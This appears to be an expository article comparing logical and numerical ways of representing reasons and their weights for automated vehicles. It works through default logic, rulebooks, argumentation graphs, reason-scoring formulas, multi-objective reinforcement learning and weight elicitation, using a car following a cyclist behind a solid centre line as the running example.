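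Suppose the road authority's guidance ranks the line rule above the cyclist's discomfort, while the manufacturer's settings rank them the other way round. A further rule gives public authorities priority over manufacturers. On an empty road, the only proper scenario contains the authority's ranking, the rule that gives it priority and the line rule, so the car stays behind the cyclist. The manufacturer's ranking is excluded because the authority's has priority. The calculation therefore determines both which ranking applies and what the car does, and someone who disagrees with the result can challenge the step that produced it.

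Sometimes neither of two conflicting reasons outranks the other. Nair and Horty recall Sartre's student, torn between fighting with the Free French and caring for his mother, and imagine someone who has promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same night. The reasons seem incomparable in the first case and are equal in the second. If the line rule and the discomfort rule were unranked, the empty road case would have two proper scenarios, one for staying and one for overtaking.

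Horty describes three ways to handle multiple scenarios. A reasoner can pick one arbitrarily, treat an action as something one ought to do if any scenario supports it, or accept only what every scenario supports. The last is the most common choice, but it gives no verdict in the cyclist case. Baum and colleagues have their agent pick a proper scenario at random, which is defensible for a single choice, but a car that picked again at every time step might start to overtake and then abandon the manoeuvre.

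Accepting whatever all the scenarios support is also controversial. Suppose a camera detects a van approaching in the opposite lane, while radar detects a parked trailer there and no moving vehicle. The reports conflict, but both imply that the lane is blocked, and many logicians would accept that conclusion. Horty objects that when two sources contradict each other, both may be wrong. In one example, a brother and sister disagree about which parent will leave you money, and it would be rash to put a deposit on a yacht just because both say you will inherit something. For the car, wrongly believing that the lane is clear is the more serious error, because it could cause a crash, while wrongly believing that it is blocked only causes a delay.

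A priority order also cannot show when several weak reasons together outweigh a stronger one, so other researchers have used numbers.

### Exceptions that cancel a rule

In the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid. But rule 129 allows them to cross "if necessary", provided the road is clear, to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. Rule 165, in *Using the road*, repeats the ban on overtaking across a solid line and refers drivers to rule 129. The cyclist in the simulation rides at 13 km/h, so the exception would apply, although the simulated road has a yellow line.

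The exception does not outweigh the prohibition. It cancels it, which requires something that a priority order lacks. Horty adds a predicate, Out(δ), meaning that rule δ is excluded from consideration, and changes the definition of triggering so that an excluded rule cannot be triggered. Rule 129 then becomes another default rule:

slow cycle ∧ clear road ∧ need to cross → Out(line rule).

Suppose an operator ranks the line rule above the discomfort rule, so that the car never breaks the law to spare the cyclist. Without the exception, the car stays behind on the empty road. When the exception is added, the only proper scenario contains the exception and the discomfort rule. The exception excludes the line rule, which can then no longer defeat the discomfort rule, so the car overtakes legally. If the cyclist speeds up to 17 km/h, the exception no longer applies and the car stays behind. The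 exception does not itself favour overtaking. If the car had only just caught up with the cyclist, and there were no other reason to pass, no rule would favour either action.

The logic does not define "clear" or "necessary". The Highway Code does not specify how far away an oncoming vehicle must be for the road to count as clear, or whether a cyclist's discomfort makes crossing necessary. A person has to define both terms before a machine can apply the rule.

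Several philosophers think that cancelling a reason is just an extreme case of weakening it. Horty once modelled exclusion in a similar way, by giving a rule a priority below some threshold, but he noticed that this also excludes every rule ranked below it. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order should stand, but the threshold would exclude it too because it ranks below the major's. Similarly, permission to cross the line shouldn't cancel every reason that ranks lower than the line, such as courtesy to the driver waiting behind. Horty's argument applies to thresholds in a fixed order, whereas a system that stored a separate number for each reason could set one to zero without changing the others.

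A rule that excludes another rule can itself be excluded. For example, if a police officer told drivers to keep to their own side, a further rule could cancel the Highway Code's exception, and the line rule would apply again.

A harder problem is whether a weak reason can exclude a strong one. Nair and Horty report that John Pollock, who first distinguished cancelling a reason from outweighing it, thought a weaker reason could not exclude a stronger one. Horty's definitions allow it, so a passenger's instruction to ignore the line could exclude the line rule, however low the instruction ranked.

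Horty tentatively suggests protecting important rules by making each one also conclude that it is not "out" (excluded). By the definitions in the same slides, this does not fully work. In a scenario where the passenger's instruction has already excluded the line rule, that rule is no longer triggered and so cannot defeat the instruction, and this scenario also passes the test. A separate protective rule that outranks the instruction would solve the problem, because the instruction excludes only the line rule and the protective rule can still defeat it.

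### General rules and particular scenes

The rules above concern one line, one cyclist and one oncoming vehicle. A car needs rules that apply to any cyclist, so Jahn and colleagues add variables. They write a general rule as P(X) → φ(X), where P is a type of fact, φ is a type of action and X is a placeholder. In a particular scene, the system replaces X with whatever satisfies P. For example, "If the car has followed cyclist X closely for a long time, overtake X" becomes a rule about the cyclist ahead.

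The general set of rules and priorities is called a reason theory, and its instance in a particular scene is called a reason model. People can review the theory once and then examine the model for any decision they want to question. If the model contains the wrong cyclist or following time, the error is in perception. If the facts are right but the verdict is bad, the theory needs changing.

Neither of two instances of the same general rule has priority over the other. Suppose a rule favours leaving room for any nearby cyclist, and a car is between two cyclists, one ahead on the right and one approaching on the left. Moving away from one brings the car closer to the other. The theory treats the two cyclists equally, which seems a sensible starting point. If one cyclist is a small child, someone has to add a rule that makes age relevant.

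Jahn and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary AI therapist. Its theory begins with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The system identifies their location as sensitive data, so the privacy rule prevents it from getting help. A human overseer objects that it should have reported the danger, so the system adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

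The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The rule about the patient's wishes now conflicts with the rule about reporting harm, and the theory doesn't rank them. GRACE treats both actions as permissible and lets the Decision-Making Module choose, perhaps by estimating the risk and the chance that intervention would succeed. Both are relevant, but this leaves the hardest moral decision in the example to the part of the system built to pursue goals. A safer design could ask the overseer, if there is time, whenever the priorities don't resolve a serious conflict.

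### Temporal logic, rulebooks and argumentation graphs

Default theories are one of several formats for reasons or traffic rules. Three others have different strengths.

| Format | What it expresses well | What it lacks in its basic form |
|---|---|---|
| Default theory | Which reasons prevail, and which facts cancel others | Durations and degrees of violation |
| Temporal-logic rules | The timing and order of events | Which rule gives way in a conflict |
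| Rulebook | How badly each possible drive violates each rule, and which rules matter more | Facts that cancel a rule |
| Argumentation graph | Which arguments attack or defend others | The content and strength of each argument |

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses it to write German motorway rules precisely enough for a computer to check a recorded drive against them. The rule on safe distances, for example, temporarily allows a shorter gap when another vehicle has just cut in. Maierhofer and other colleagues extended the approach to intersections in 2022.

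In the default theory, "the car has followed closely for a long time" is a single unexplained fact. Temporal logic can define it. If H<sub>[0,10]</sub> means "at every moment in the last 10 seconds", then

H<sub>[0,10]</sub>(gap ≤ 10 m)

is true when the car has stayed within 10 metres of the cyclist for that long. The British rule is also easy to write: always, if the car is crossing the line to overtake a cycle, then crossing is necessary, the road is clear and the cycle is travelling at 16 km/h or less.

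A list of such formulas does not specify which takes priority when they conflict. If one formula forbids crossing a solid line and another requires the car to overtake after following another vehicle closely for a long time, no drive satisfies both, and ordinary temporal logic can show only that the requirements are inconsistent. It also treats a formula as either satisfied or violated, so touching the line counts the same as driving along the wrong side of the road. Later work measures how far a drive is from violating a formula, which makes the rules partly numerical.

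Censi, Slutsky and colleagues designed rulebooks for conflicts of this kind while building automated cars at nuTonomy, and introduced them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores a possible drive by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance, and the rules have a priority order. One drive is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule of higher priority.

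Suppose the first priority is avoiding near misses, the second is limiting close following, and the third is staying on the correct side of the line. On an empty road, three possible drives might score as follows.

| Drive | Near misses | Further seconds of close following | Seconds across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following at 10 metres | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Overtake | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Drop back to 40 metres | 0 | 2 | 0 |

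Overtaking is better than following at 10 metres, because the rule against following closely ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Dropping back is better still, because it equals overtaking on the first two rules and never crosses the line. The default theory didn't produce this option because its discomfort rule specified overtaking as the remedy. A rulebook compares complete drives, so it can select any solution that the vehicle's planner proposes. If the designer added a rule against delaying the passengers and ranked it above the line rule, overtaking would again be the best option.

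The law stays in a rulebook even when a stronger consideration prevails. If a vehicle is approaching, waiting half a metre over the line and waiting on the correct side score the same for near misses and close following, so the law against crossing the line breaks the tie in favour of the correct side.

However, strict priorities let a tiny improvement on a higher-ranked rule outweigh any violation of a lower-ranked one. If close following ranks above crossing the line, avoiding a tenth of a second of close following justifies any amount of driving on the wrong side, provided there are no near misses. A designer can reduce this problem by ignoring small violations, but has to choose the tolerance. The designer also has to write exceptions such as rule 129 into the scoring formula, so that seconds across the line count as zero when the cycle is slow and the road is clear. The final score would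 then not distinguish a car that never crossed the line from one that crossed it with permission.

An argumentation graph makes relations between reasons easier to see. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. In Phan Minh Dung's standard theory, a set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack each other and the set defends them all by attacking every argument that attacks any of them. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, review this theory before adding weights to it.

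In the cyclist case with an oncoming vehicle, the argument from discomfort attacks the argument from the line, and the argument from the oncoming vehicle attacks the argument from discomfort. Nothing attacks the argument from the oncoming vehicle, and it defends the argument from the line, so the largest admissible set contains both. The verdict is still to stay behind the cyclist, but the law is now among the grounds for it.

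Argumentation graphs and default logics can still be compatible. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) proves that the conclusions of Brewka's logic match those of the justified arguments in a suitable argumentation system. The result for the line depends on how each system defines defeat. A basic graph doesn't include what its arguments mean, so someone must use the priorities to decide which way the arrows point before drawing it.

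Baldi and colleagues put weights on the attacks and let the user set an "inconsistency budget", which is how much conflict to ignore. They apply this to a care robot whose patient refuses medication. On a scale of 10, the risk of physical harm is 7 and the patient's reluctance is 9. With a budget of zero, the two acceptable positions are to respect the patient's autonomy and withhold the medicine, or to promote the patient's welfare and give it. With a budget of 7, the user can also keep both principles, but that position supports both giving and withholding the medicine, and the robot cannot do both.

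They break the tie by comparing the weights of the two actions, 9 for withholding the medicine and 7 for giving it, and arrive at a slight recommendation that the robot respect the refusal. They deliberately assign weights only to facts about the situation, not to ethical principles. But the 9 measures reluctance and the 7 measures risk, so comparing them assumes that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of risk. That assumption is a judgement about the relative importance of autonomy and welfare, and it does not follow from the facts about the patient.

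## How can reasons be written as numbers?

A number can record how far a reason is satisfied, and numbers for different people can be added up. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the car behind the cyclist. It sets out a formula for each of three people, scores four possible drives and compares the totals. The method uses no language model, so anyone with the formulas can check the arithmetic.

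In their version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h where the limit is 30. The road has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and nobody is coming the other way.

### A formula for each person

A reason function gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car's behaviour satisfies one person's reason. The policymaker wants the car to stay on its own side of the road, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and not to be followed closely for long. Each score stays at 1 until the car passes a threshold, then decays exponentially.

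| Person | What lowers the score | Score past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Being *x* metres over the centre line | e<sup>−0.2x</sup> |
| Driver | Following closely for *s* seconds too long | e<sup>−0.2s</sup> |
| Cyclist | Being *y* metres too close and following for *z* seconds too long | e<sup>−0.2y</sup> × e<sup>−0.2z</sup> |

The same researchers used almost identical formulas in a companion system, which replans the car's route when a score falls too low. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) sets that system's thresholds at 12 metres and 10 seconds for the driver and 8 metres and 5 seconds for the cyclist. If the car is farther away than the distance threshold, the score is 1, however long it has been following.

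Driving 1.75 metres over the line, in the middle of the oncoming lane, lowers the policymaker's score from 1 to e<sup>−0.35</sup>, or 0.70. Waiting 5 seconds past the threshold lowers the driver's score further, from 1 to e<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37. Even at the far edge of the road, 3.5 metres over the line, the policymaker's score is 0.50. The other two scores can fall almost to zero, so giving all three people equal weight does not give them equal influence.

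The constant 0.2 causes this imbalance. It is applied per metre in one formula and per second in another, so a metre over the line and a second of extra waiting both multiply a score by 0.82. This equivalence is arbitrary. If the researchers had measured the distance in feet and kept 0.2, the same position in the oncoming lane would have scored 0.32 instead of 0.70. They say that the constants are adjustable, but any choice of constants determines how much breaking the law counts relative to delaying the driver, before anyone has chosen a weight.

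The exponential curve also falls more slowly as the wait gets longer. The first second past the threshold lowers the driver's score by 0.18 and the tenth by only 0.03, although one would expect impatience to grow. Suryana and colleagues defend the exponential partly by citing Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones, but a finding about probabilities doesn't obviously apply to time spent behind a bicycle.

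Following a cyclist for a long time lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's. After 15 seconds within 8 metres, the driver's score is 0.37 and the cyclist's is at most 0.14. Including both is not double-counting, because the driver's delay and the cyclist's discomfort are separate harms. However, the total depends on which people the designers include. If they had added an oncoming driver who relies on the line, a second person's score would have favoured obeying the law.

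The driver's formula measures closeness to the cyclist instead of delay. Suppose the car drops back to 13 metres and drives at 5 km/h. It is on its own side of the road, more than 12 metres from the cyclist and well outside the cyclist's 8 metres. With the companion system's thresholds, all three scores are therefore 1, a perfect result, even though the driver will arrive just as late.

### Scoring the four drives

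To score a whole drive, the researchers calculate each person's score at every time step and take the average, F. They then multiply each average by that person's weight, w, and add the results:

S = B × (w<sub>1</sub>F<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>F<sub>3</sub>).

The weights sum to 1, and B is a balance term that equals 1 when the weights are equal. In the full formula, one person can also have several reasons, each with its own weight, but in this experiment each person has only one.

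| Drive | How the researchers describe its priorities |
|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | Favours the driver, with limited concern for the cyclist and policymaker |
| Overtake with a medium gap | Balances the driver and cyclist, with moderate concern for the policymaker |
| Overtake with a large gap | Favours the cyclist and driver, with least concern for the policymaker |
| Keep following | Favours the policymaker and neglects the other two |

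With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues stress that the framework is not an endorsement of breaking the law and only shows the tension between the reasons. They also use the example to illustrate putting safety and comfort ahead of strict rule-following, which is odd because the highest-scoring option was the closest pass.

The formulas suggest why it won. Suppose the car is alongside the cyclist, 1 metre away and half a metre over the line. With the companion system's thresholds, and ignoring any earlier close following, the cyclist's score is 0.25 and the policymaker's is 0.90. If the car moves another metre to the left, the cyclist's score rises only to 0.30 while the policymaker's falls to 0.74, so the wider pass has the lower total. An 8-metre threshold may suit a following car, but during a pass it gives a frightening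 gap and a comfortable one almost the same score. As long as the car is over the line in an ordinary pass, moving closer to the cyclist raises the total, and only the path planner's collision avoidance limits this.

Averaging over time also favours overtaking. If a pass lowers the cyclist's score to 0.25 for 2 seconds of a 20-second drive and the score is otherwise 1, the average is 0.93. Following steadily at 5 metres gives at most 0.55. A short, dangerous moment can therefore lower the average less than a long, mildly unpleasant one, which may be right for comfort but is a poor way to score safety.

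When the researchers varied the weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first if the driver had most of the weight, the large-gap overtake if the cyclist did, and following if the policymaker did. Small changes in the weights sometimes changed which option ranked first. The researchers describe no set of weights for which the medium-gap overtake alone ranked first, although it was the obvious compromise.

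A weighted sum can fail to select a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose one drive scores 0.9 for the driver and 0.1 for the cyclist, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.45 for both. With equal weights, the first two get 0.50 and the third gets 0.45, and unequal weights favour one of the first two. A rule that maximised the lowest individual score would choose the third.

### The balance term

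Suryana and colleagues added the balance term because a system that gives someone's reasons zero weight fails to track them. The term compares the actual weights with ideal ones, w\*, which are normally equal:

B = (1 − RMS(w − w\*) / ‖w\*‖) × min(w<sub>i</sub> / w<sub>i</sub>\*).

RMS is the root mean square, a kind of average size of the deviations, and ‖w\*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. The last factor is the smallest ratio of an actual weight to its ideal, so B is zero if anyone's actual weight is zero.

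For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the root mean square deviation is 0.189 and ‖w\*‖ is 0.577. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.327. The smallest ratio is 0.6, so B = (1 − 0.327) × 0.6, or about 0.40. The paper reports 0.487, which equals (1 − 0.189) × 0.6, so its calculation probably left out the division by ‖w\*‖.

The design of the balance function, B, is a bigger problem than the slip. B depends only on the weights, so once they are fixed it multiplies every drive's score by the same number and cannot change which drive comes first. The paper says B may also need updating when new weights fail to change the decision, but that would only rescale the scores.

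The term also does not protect people who are given no weight. If the cyclist's weight is zero, every drive scores zero, including the ones that are good for the cyclist. This explains why the researchers found no clear preference when one person had no weight. Because of the term, totals are also hard to compare across weightings. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even a drive that satisfied everyone completely would score only 0.40. To protect people, a term would have to depend on how each drive treats them, for example by setting a minimum for every individual score.

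### Replanning when a score falls too low

The companion system sets such a minimum at 0.7. Its path planner looks for the route with the lowest total penalty, which combines length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and breaches of traffic rules. The penalty for a breach is normally so high that the planner treats the opposite lane much like an obstacle. When anyone's score drops below 0.7, the system orders a new search, and the penalty for using the forbidden lane can temporarily fall.

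Suryana and colleagues simulated the car with and without this system. Without it, the car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the driver's fell almost to zero, and the cyclist's fluctuated with the gap but declined overall. With the system, the car replanned after 11.5 seconds, overtook, and reached the goal in 18 seconds. The scores dipped during the pass and returned to 1 once the car was back in its lane.

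The printed formulas do not quite reproduce this. The researchers say that the driver's score had fallen below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, but even if the car had been within 12 metres the whole time, the score would still have been 0.74 and would have reached 0.7 only at about 11.8 seconds. This article also reverses a sign in the formula for the cyclist's distance, so a car 3 metres away would score 2.7 on a scale that ends at 1. The article on the four drives prints the formula correctly.

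The minimum also protects some people much more than others. The policymaker's score is 0.705 when the car is 1.75 metres over the line, so the car could drive indefinitely down the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane without triggering the alarm. With the sign corrected, the cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within 6.2 metres, so any overtake on a 7-metre road would trigger it. Following within 12 metres also triggers it once the driver has waited long enough. Dropping back beyond 12 metres would satisfy all three minimums, but the simulated car overtook.

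The system also responds to every alarm in much the same way. Lowering the penalty for using the forbidden lane is sensible when a driver is delayed, but it would be wrong if the car had already strayed too far into that lane. The researchers acknowledge that the alarm does not resolve conflicts between reasons, and they leave the choice among new routes to future work.

### Adding reasons up

Adding weights lets several weak reasons outweigh a strong one. Suppose the double line has a weight of 3 in favour of staying behind. The cyclist's discomfort has a weight of 2 in favour of overtaking, and the passengers' delay and the delay to a car behind each have a weight of 1. Overtaking wins by 4 to 3. In a priority order with the double line at the top, staying behind would win however many lesser reasons favoured overtaking.

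A sum also counts reasons that are outweighed. If an oncoming vehicle adds 6 to the case for staying, the totals are 9 to 4 for staying, and the line contributes 3 of the 9. In Horty's logic, the line no longer counted as a reason to stay once the discomfort rule defeated it.

However, six more cars in the queue would make the score 10 to 9 in favour of overtaking into the path of the oncoming vehicle. That result is wrong because a long queue can't justify a head-on collision, though it might justify breaking the law.

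*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes an imaginary hospital robot that must choose between answering a patient's request and recharging its battery, without knowing how urgent the request is. For each option, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible case by the importance of each moral principle that applies, and adds up the results. It then adds the option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary goals. An option with 18 points of moral support and 3 of usefulness beats one with 10 of each, by 21 to 20.

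Baum and colleagues admit that this makes firm guarantees almost impossible. Nobody could verify that the robot would always attempt a rescue, however small the chance of success, because a more probable but less important consideration might outweigh that chance. They call simple addition controversial and want stricter limits for dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons.

A strict priority order gives those guarantees, but in general no single number can represent it. With three yes-or-no reasons and no uncertainty, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would work, since 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. Probabilities make this impossible, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The standard theory of expected utility assumes continuity, which means that if you prefer overtaking safely to following, and following to crashing, then some gamble between a safe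 overtake and a crash is exactly as good as following. Someone who puts safety strictly first rejects every such gamble, however small the chance of a crash. Hausner proved in 1954 that if their preferences are otherwise consistent, a list of numbers can represent them. To choose between two options, one compares the first number in each list, and looks at the second only if the first are equal.

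The weakness of strict priorities in rulebooks is worse here, because every manoeuvre carries some risk of a crash. A car that followed a strict priority list would choose the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk, and the cyclist's comfort would matter only if the estimated risks were exactly tied.

### When weights depend on one another

Adding the weights of reasons relies on the doubtful assumption that each weight stays the same whatever other reasons are present. Suppose the gap before an oncoming vehicle is adequate but not generous, and the car is heavily loaded and accelerates slowly. Each fact alone may be only a slight reason not to overtake, but together they may be decisive. If each has a fixed weight of 1, their sum is always 2, which may be too low to reflect their combined force.

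One reply is that the designer has chosen the wrong reasons to add. Heat and rain count against going for a run only because they make it miserable, so the misery is the more fundamental reason and the one to weigh. Similarly, the gap and the slow acceleration matter because they determine how much time will be left after the pass, and a formula can score that time directly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chris Tucker defends a restricted form of addition, in which the reasons must be fundamental and must not overlap, the options they bear on must be fully specified, and anything that changes the weights must be held fixed. In driving, for example, a complete drive is closer to a fully specified option than the choice to "overtake" is. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that we can still picture reasons being weighed on a scale even if context changes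 their weights.

If the weight of a reason depends on context, a machine has to work out the weights for each scene before adding them. For example, a police officer's signal to cross a line on the road could multiply the weight of the reason not to cross it by zero. But the designer has to write the function that sets the weights, which may be as hard as the original problem. If Dancy's particularism is right, no such function will be complete.

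Suryana and colleagues' formula for the cyclist already makes one consideration depend on another, because it multiplies distance by following time. But it gives extra following time less weight when the car is closer, whereas most cyclists would presumably mind it more. When the car is just inside the 8-metre threshold, following for 5 seconds too long lowers the cyclist's score by 0.63. At 3 metres, where the score is already down to 0.37, the same 5 seconds lower it by only 0.23.

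Choosing the highest total leaves only one acceptable option unless there is a tie, so it cannot represent Gert's distinction between justifying and requiring weight.

### Rewards as reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik ask whether a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can represent a reason. One could say that if overtaking earns a negative reward in some situation, that fact is a reason against overtaking there. They argue that a reward cannot represent a verdict such as "right" or "wrong", because rewards come in degrees and those verdicts do not.

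They see two problems with this. The first is that there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but an action in a given situation has only one reward. They think this matters less when an action can have several outcomes with different rewards, or when the rewards count for or against a whole policy. The second problem, which they consider more important, is that promises, harms and other reasons differ in kind, so a reason should be more than a number that can always be added to others.

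For example, a reward of −1 for overtaking does not show which reasons produced it. It might combine −3 for crossing the line with +2 for relieving the cyclist, or it might be a small penalty for wasting fuel. If the line were removed, the first reward would become +2 and the second would stay at −1.

Knoks and Slavkovik also consider reading the reward as an amount of goodness, but this reading has the same problem. A single reward allows only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, whereas smoking a cigarette is good because it is pleasant and bad because it is unhealthy.

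A reward vector, or list of separate rewards, avoids part of the problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes algorithms that learn from such lists in a fixed order of priority. They search for policies that maximise the first expected reward, then choose from those the policies that maximise the second, and so on. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, use this approach for moral values. They trained an agent on safety, comfort and "achievement", meaning its own objective, and found that its behaviour depended on how the three were ranked.

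Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single reward because the separate entries can stand for different moral reasons. But they object that the order is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, yet in other cases a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. A designer could partly address this objection by giving trivial effects on welfare a reward of zero, so that the next entry decides. Any welfare effect with a reward above zero would still take priority over every promise, however serious.

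Knoks and Slavkovik also object to counting achievement as a moral value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues never rank it first, but they allow it to rank above other values. A car that ranked safety first, achievement second and the cyclist's comfort third would follow the cyclist as closely as safety allowed whenever that saved a second. Knoks and Slavkovik would put achievement last, so that the agent used its own goal only to choose among the morally best policies. The order of the moral values would still be fixed before the car met any particular cyclist. The alternative is to train a policy that receives its priorities as an input, so that they can change from one scene to the next.

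## Where do the reasons and their weights come from?

A designer who ranks a cyclist's comfort above obeying a traffic law, or equates a metre over the line with a second of delay, needs some basis for the choice. Researchers have looked for that basis in four places.

| Source | What people supply | What the designer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | Opinions and explanations | A list of reasons and a rough order |
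| Judged cases | Verdicts | Numerical weights |
| Case-by-case correction | Verdicts, each with a reason | Rules and priorities among them |
| The public | Values, and views on which are wiser | A map of values for each context |

### Interviews with experts

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts on automated vehicles to an interview, and 18 accepted, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Their list shows participants from four countries (the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel), although the researchers say seven, which is the number of countries to which they sent invitations.

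The expert interviews began by asking what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The analysis separated the behaviour each expert wanted from the reason for it, then sorted the reasons into four layers, from broad norms to moment-by-moment control. Grouping similar reasons produced the 13 categories later used in the CARE-Drive prompt. No new category appeared after the 14th interview, so more interviews with similar people would probably have added little.

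Support for these categories is uneven, and five of them (environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, vigilance and readiness, and control transition) have support from only one expert each. The researchers also measured independent coders' agreement about the layers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but no more than 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.18 for operational ones. The coders settled their differences by discussion.

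The experts then watched the video of the Tesla behind the cyclist and predicted what the car would do. They were deliberately not asked what it should do, but some volunteered a view. The article identifies six, a third of the sample, who said the car should overtake and one, the only legal specialist, who said it should follow. Five others predicted that the human driver would take control and overtake, without saying what the car should do.

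In the CARE-Drive article, Suryana and colleagues cite a "clear majority" for overtaking. This majority may come from a later interview question, in which the experts ranked the possible manoeuvres, but the interview article does not analyse the answers.

The article reports how the experts ranked three people's aims. The cyclist wanted a safe buffer, the policymaker had put the double line there for public safety, and the passenger wanted to reach the office on time.

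| Person | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The remaining expert refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations should determine what the car does.

Suryana and colleagues derive three principles from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it to protect vulnerable people or avoid wider harms such as discomfort and confusion, as long as safety is fully maintained. Any departure should serve the public and not only the car's occupants.

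The ranking supports the first principle better than it supports overtaking, because dropping back to 40 metres would also give the cyclist a buffer, without crossing the line. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one person's aim matters than another's. When the same research group scored four possible drives, it normally treated equal weights for the cyclist, driver and policymaker as ideal, which is hard to reconcile with 12 of 17 experts putting the cyclist first.

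An expert may also give the law a different weight in a particular case than in general. One expert, whom the researchers describe as an advocate of strict rule-following, said that a car should follow traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear, but was also among the six who wanted the car to overtake. Broad categories can also hide disagreements. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic. A designer who recorded only "safety" would lose the facts each expert had in mind.

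### Weights that reproduce verdicts

A person may have a firm view about what to do on a particular road without being able to say how much weight a solid line should carry as a reason. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) infers the weights from such views.

In one model, each reason has a default weight, which other facts can raise, lower or cancel. Suppose you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece. You promised your mother you would eat it, and you would enjoy it, and each of these reasons has a weight of 2. Your niece's hunger (3) and her enjoyment (2) favour giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). Eating the cake has the higher total, 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which cuts its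 weight from 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now has the higher total, 4 to 2.

To learn the weights, the designer first draws a network showing which facts bear on which actions and on which other reasons. People then judge a set of cases, and a genetic algorithm searches for weights that reproduce their verdicts. It starts with ten candidate sets in which every weight is 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each candidate scores a point for every case in which it permits exactly the actions people judged permissible. For up to 100 rounds, the algorithm tends to keep the high scorers, swaps weights between some candidates, changes a few weights at random and scores the candidates again.

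Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial cases generated from networks with known weights. They used 200 cases for the search and 300 for testing. The estimated weights gave the right verdict in roughly 90% of the test cases when the network had 50 considerations, and in more than 80% when it had 100. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one.

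The weights contributed less than these figures suggest. When the researchers gave every consideration the same weight, without any learning, they still got 62% to 73% of the verdicts right, depending on the formula for combining weights. They say good estimates added 30 to 40 percentage points, but their tables imply 22 to 28. Most of the accuracy came from the network, which somebody has to draw by hand. They suggest consulting domain experts, such as professional ethicists, so this method still depends on something like the interviews.

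Their robustness test was also easier than real conditions because it used random errors, which largely cancel out, whereas people's errors can share a bias. If none of the judges had ever cycled in traffic, they might all underrate the discomfort of being followed closely, and the algorithm would learn their mistake.

Karagulle and colleagues apply a related idea to driving in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. People compare two drives and say which they prefer. The traffic rules are formulas in temporal logic with adjustable weights, and the method looks for weights that make each preferred drive satisfy the rules to a greater degree than the rejected one. The researchers tried this in a small study with a simulated stop sign and a simulated pedestrian crossing. The weights can change which lawful drive scores best, but they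 can't make a drive that breaks the rules count as compliant. The method could therefore learn how gently a passenger likes to stop, but not whether a cyclist's discomfort justifies crossing a solid line.

### Why different weights can fit the same verdicts

Suppose a judge says that the car should overtake the cyclist on an empty road but stay behind if a vehicle is approaching. The centre line and the approaching vehicle favour staying behind, and the cyclist's discomfort favours overtaking. Two quite different sets of weights each reproduce both verdicts.

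| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the line | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of the discomfort | 2 | 5 |
| Weight of the approaching vehicle | 5 | 2 |
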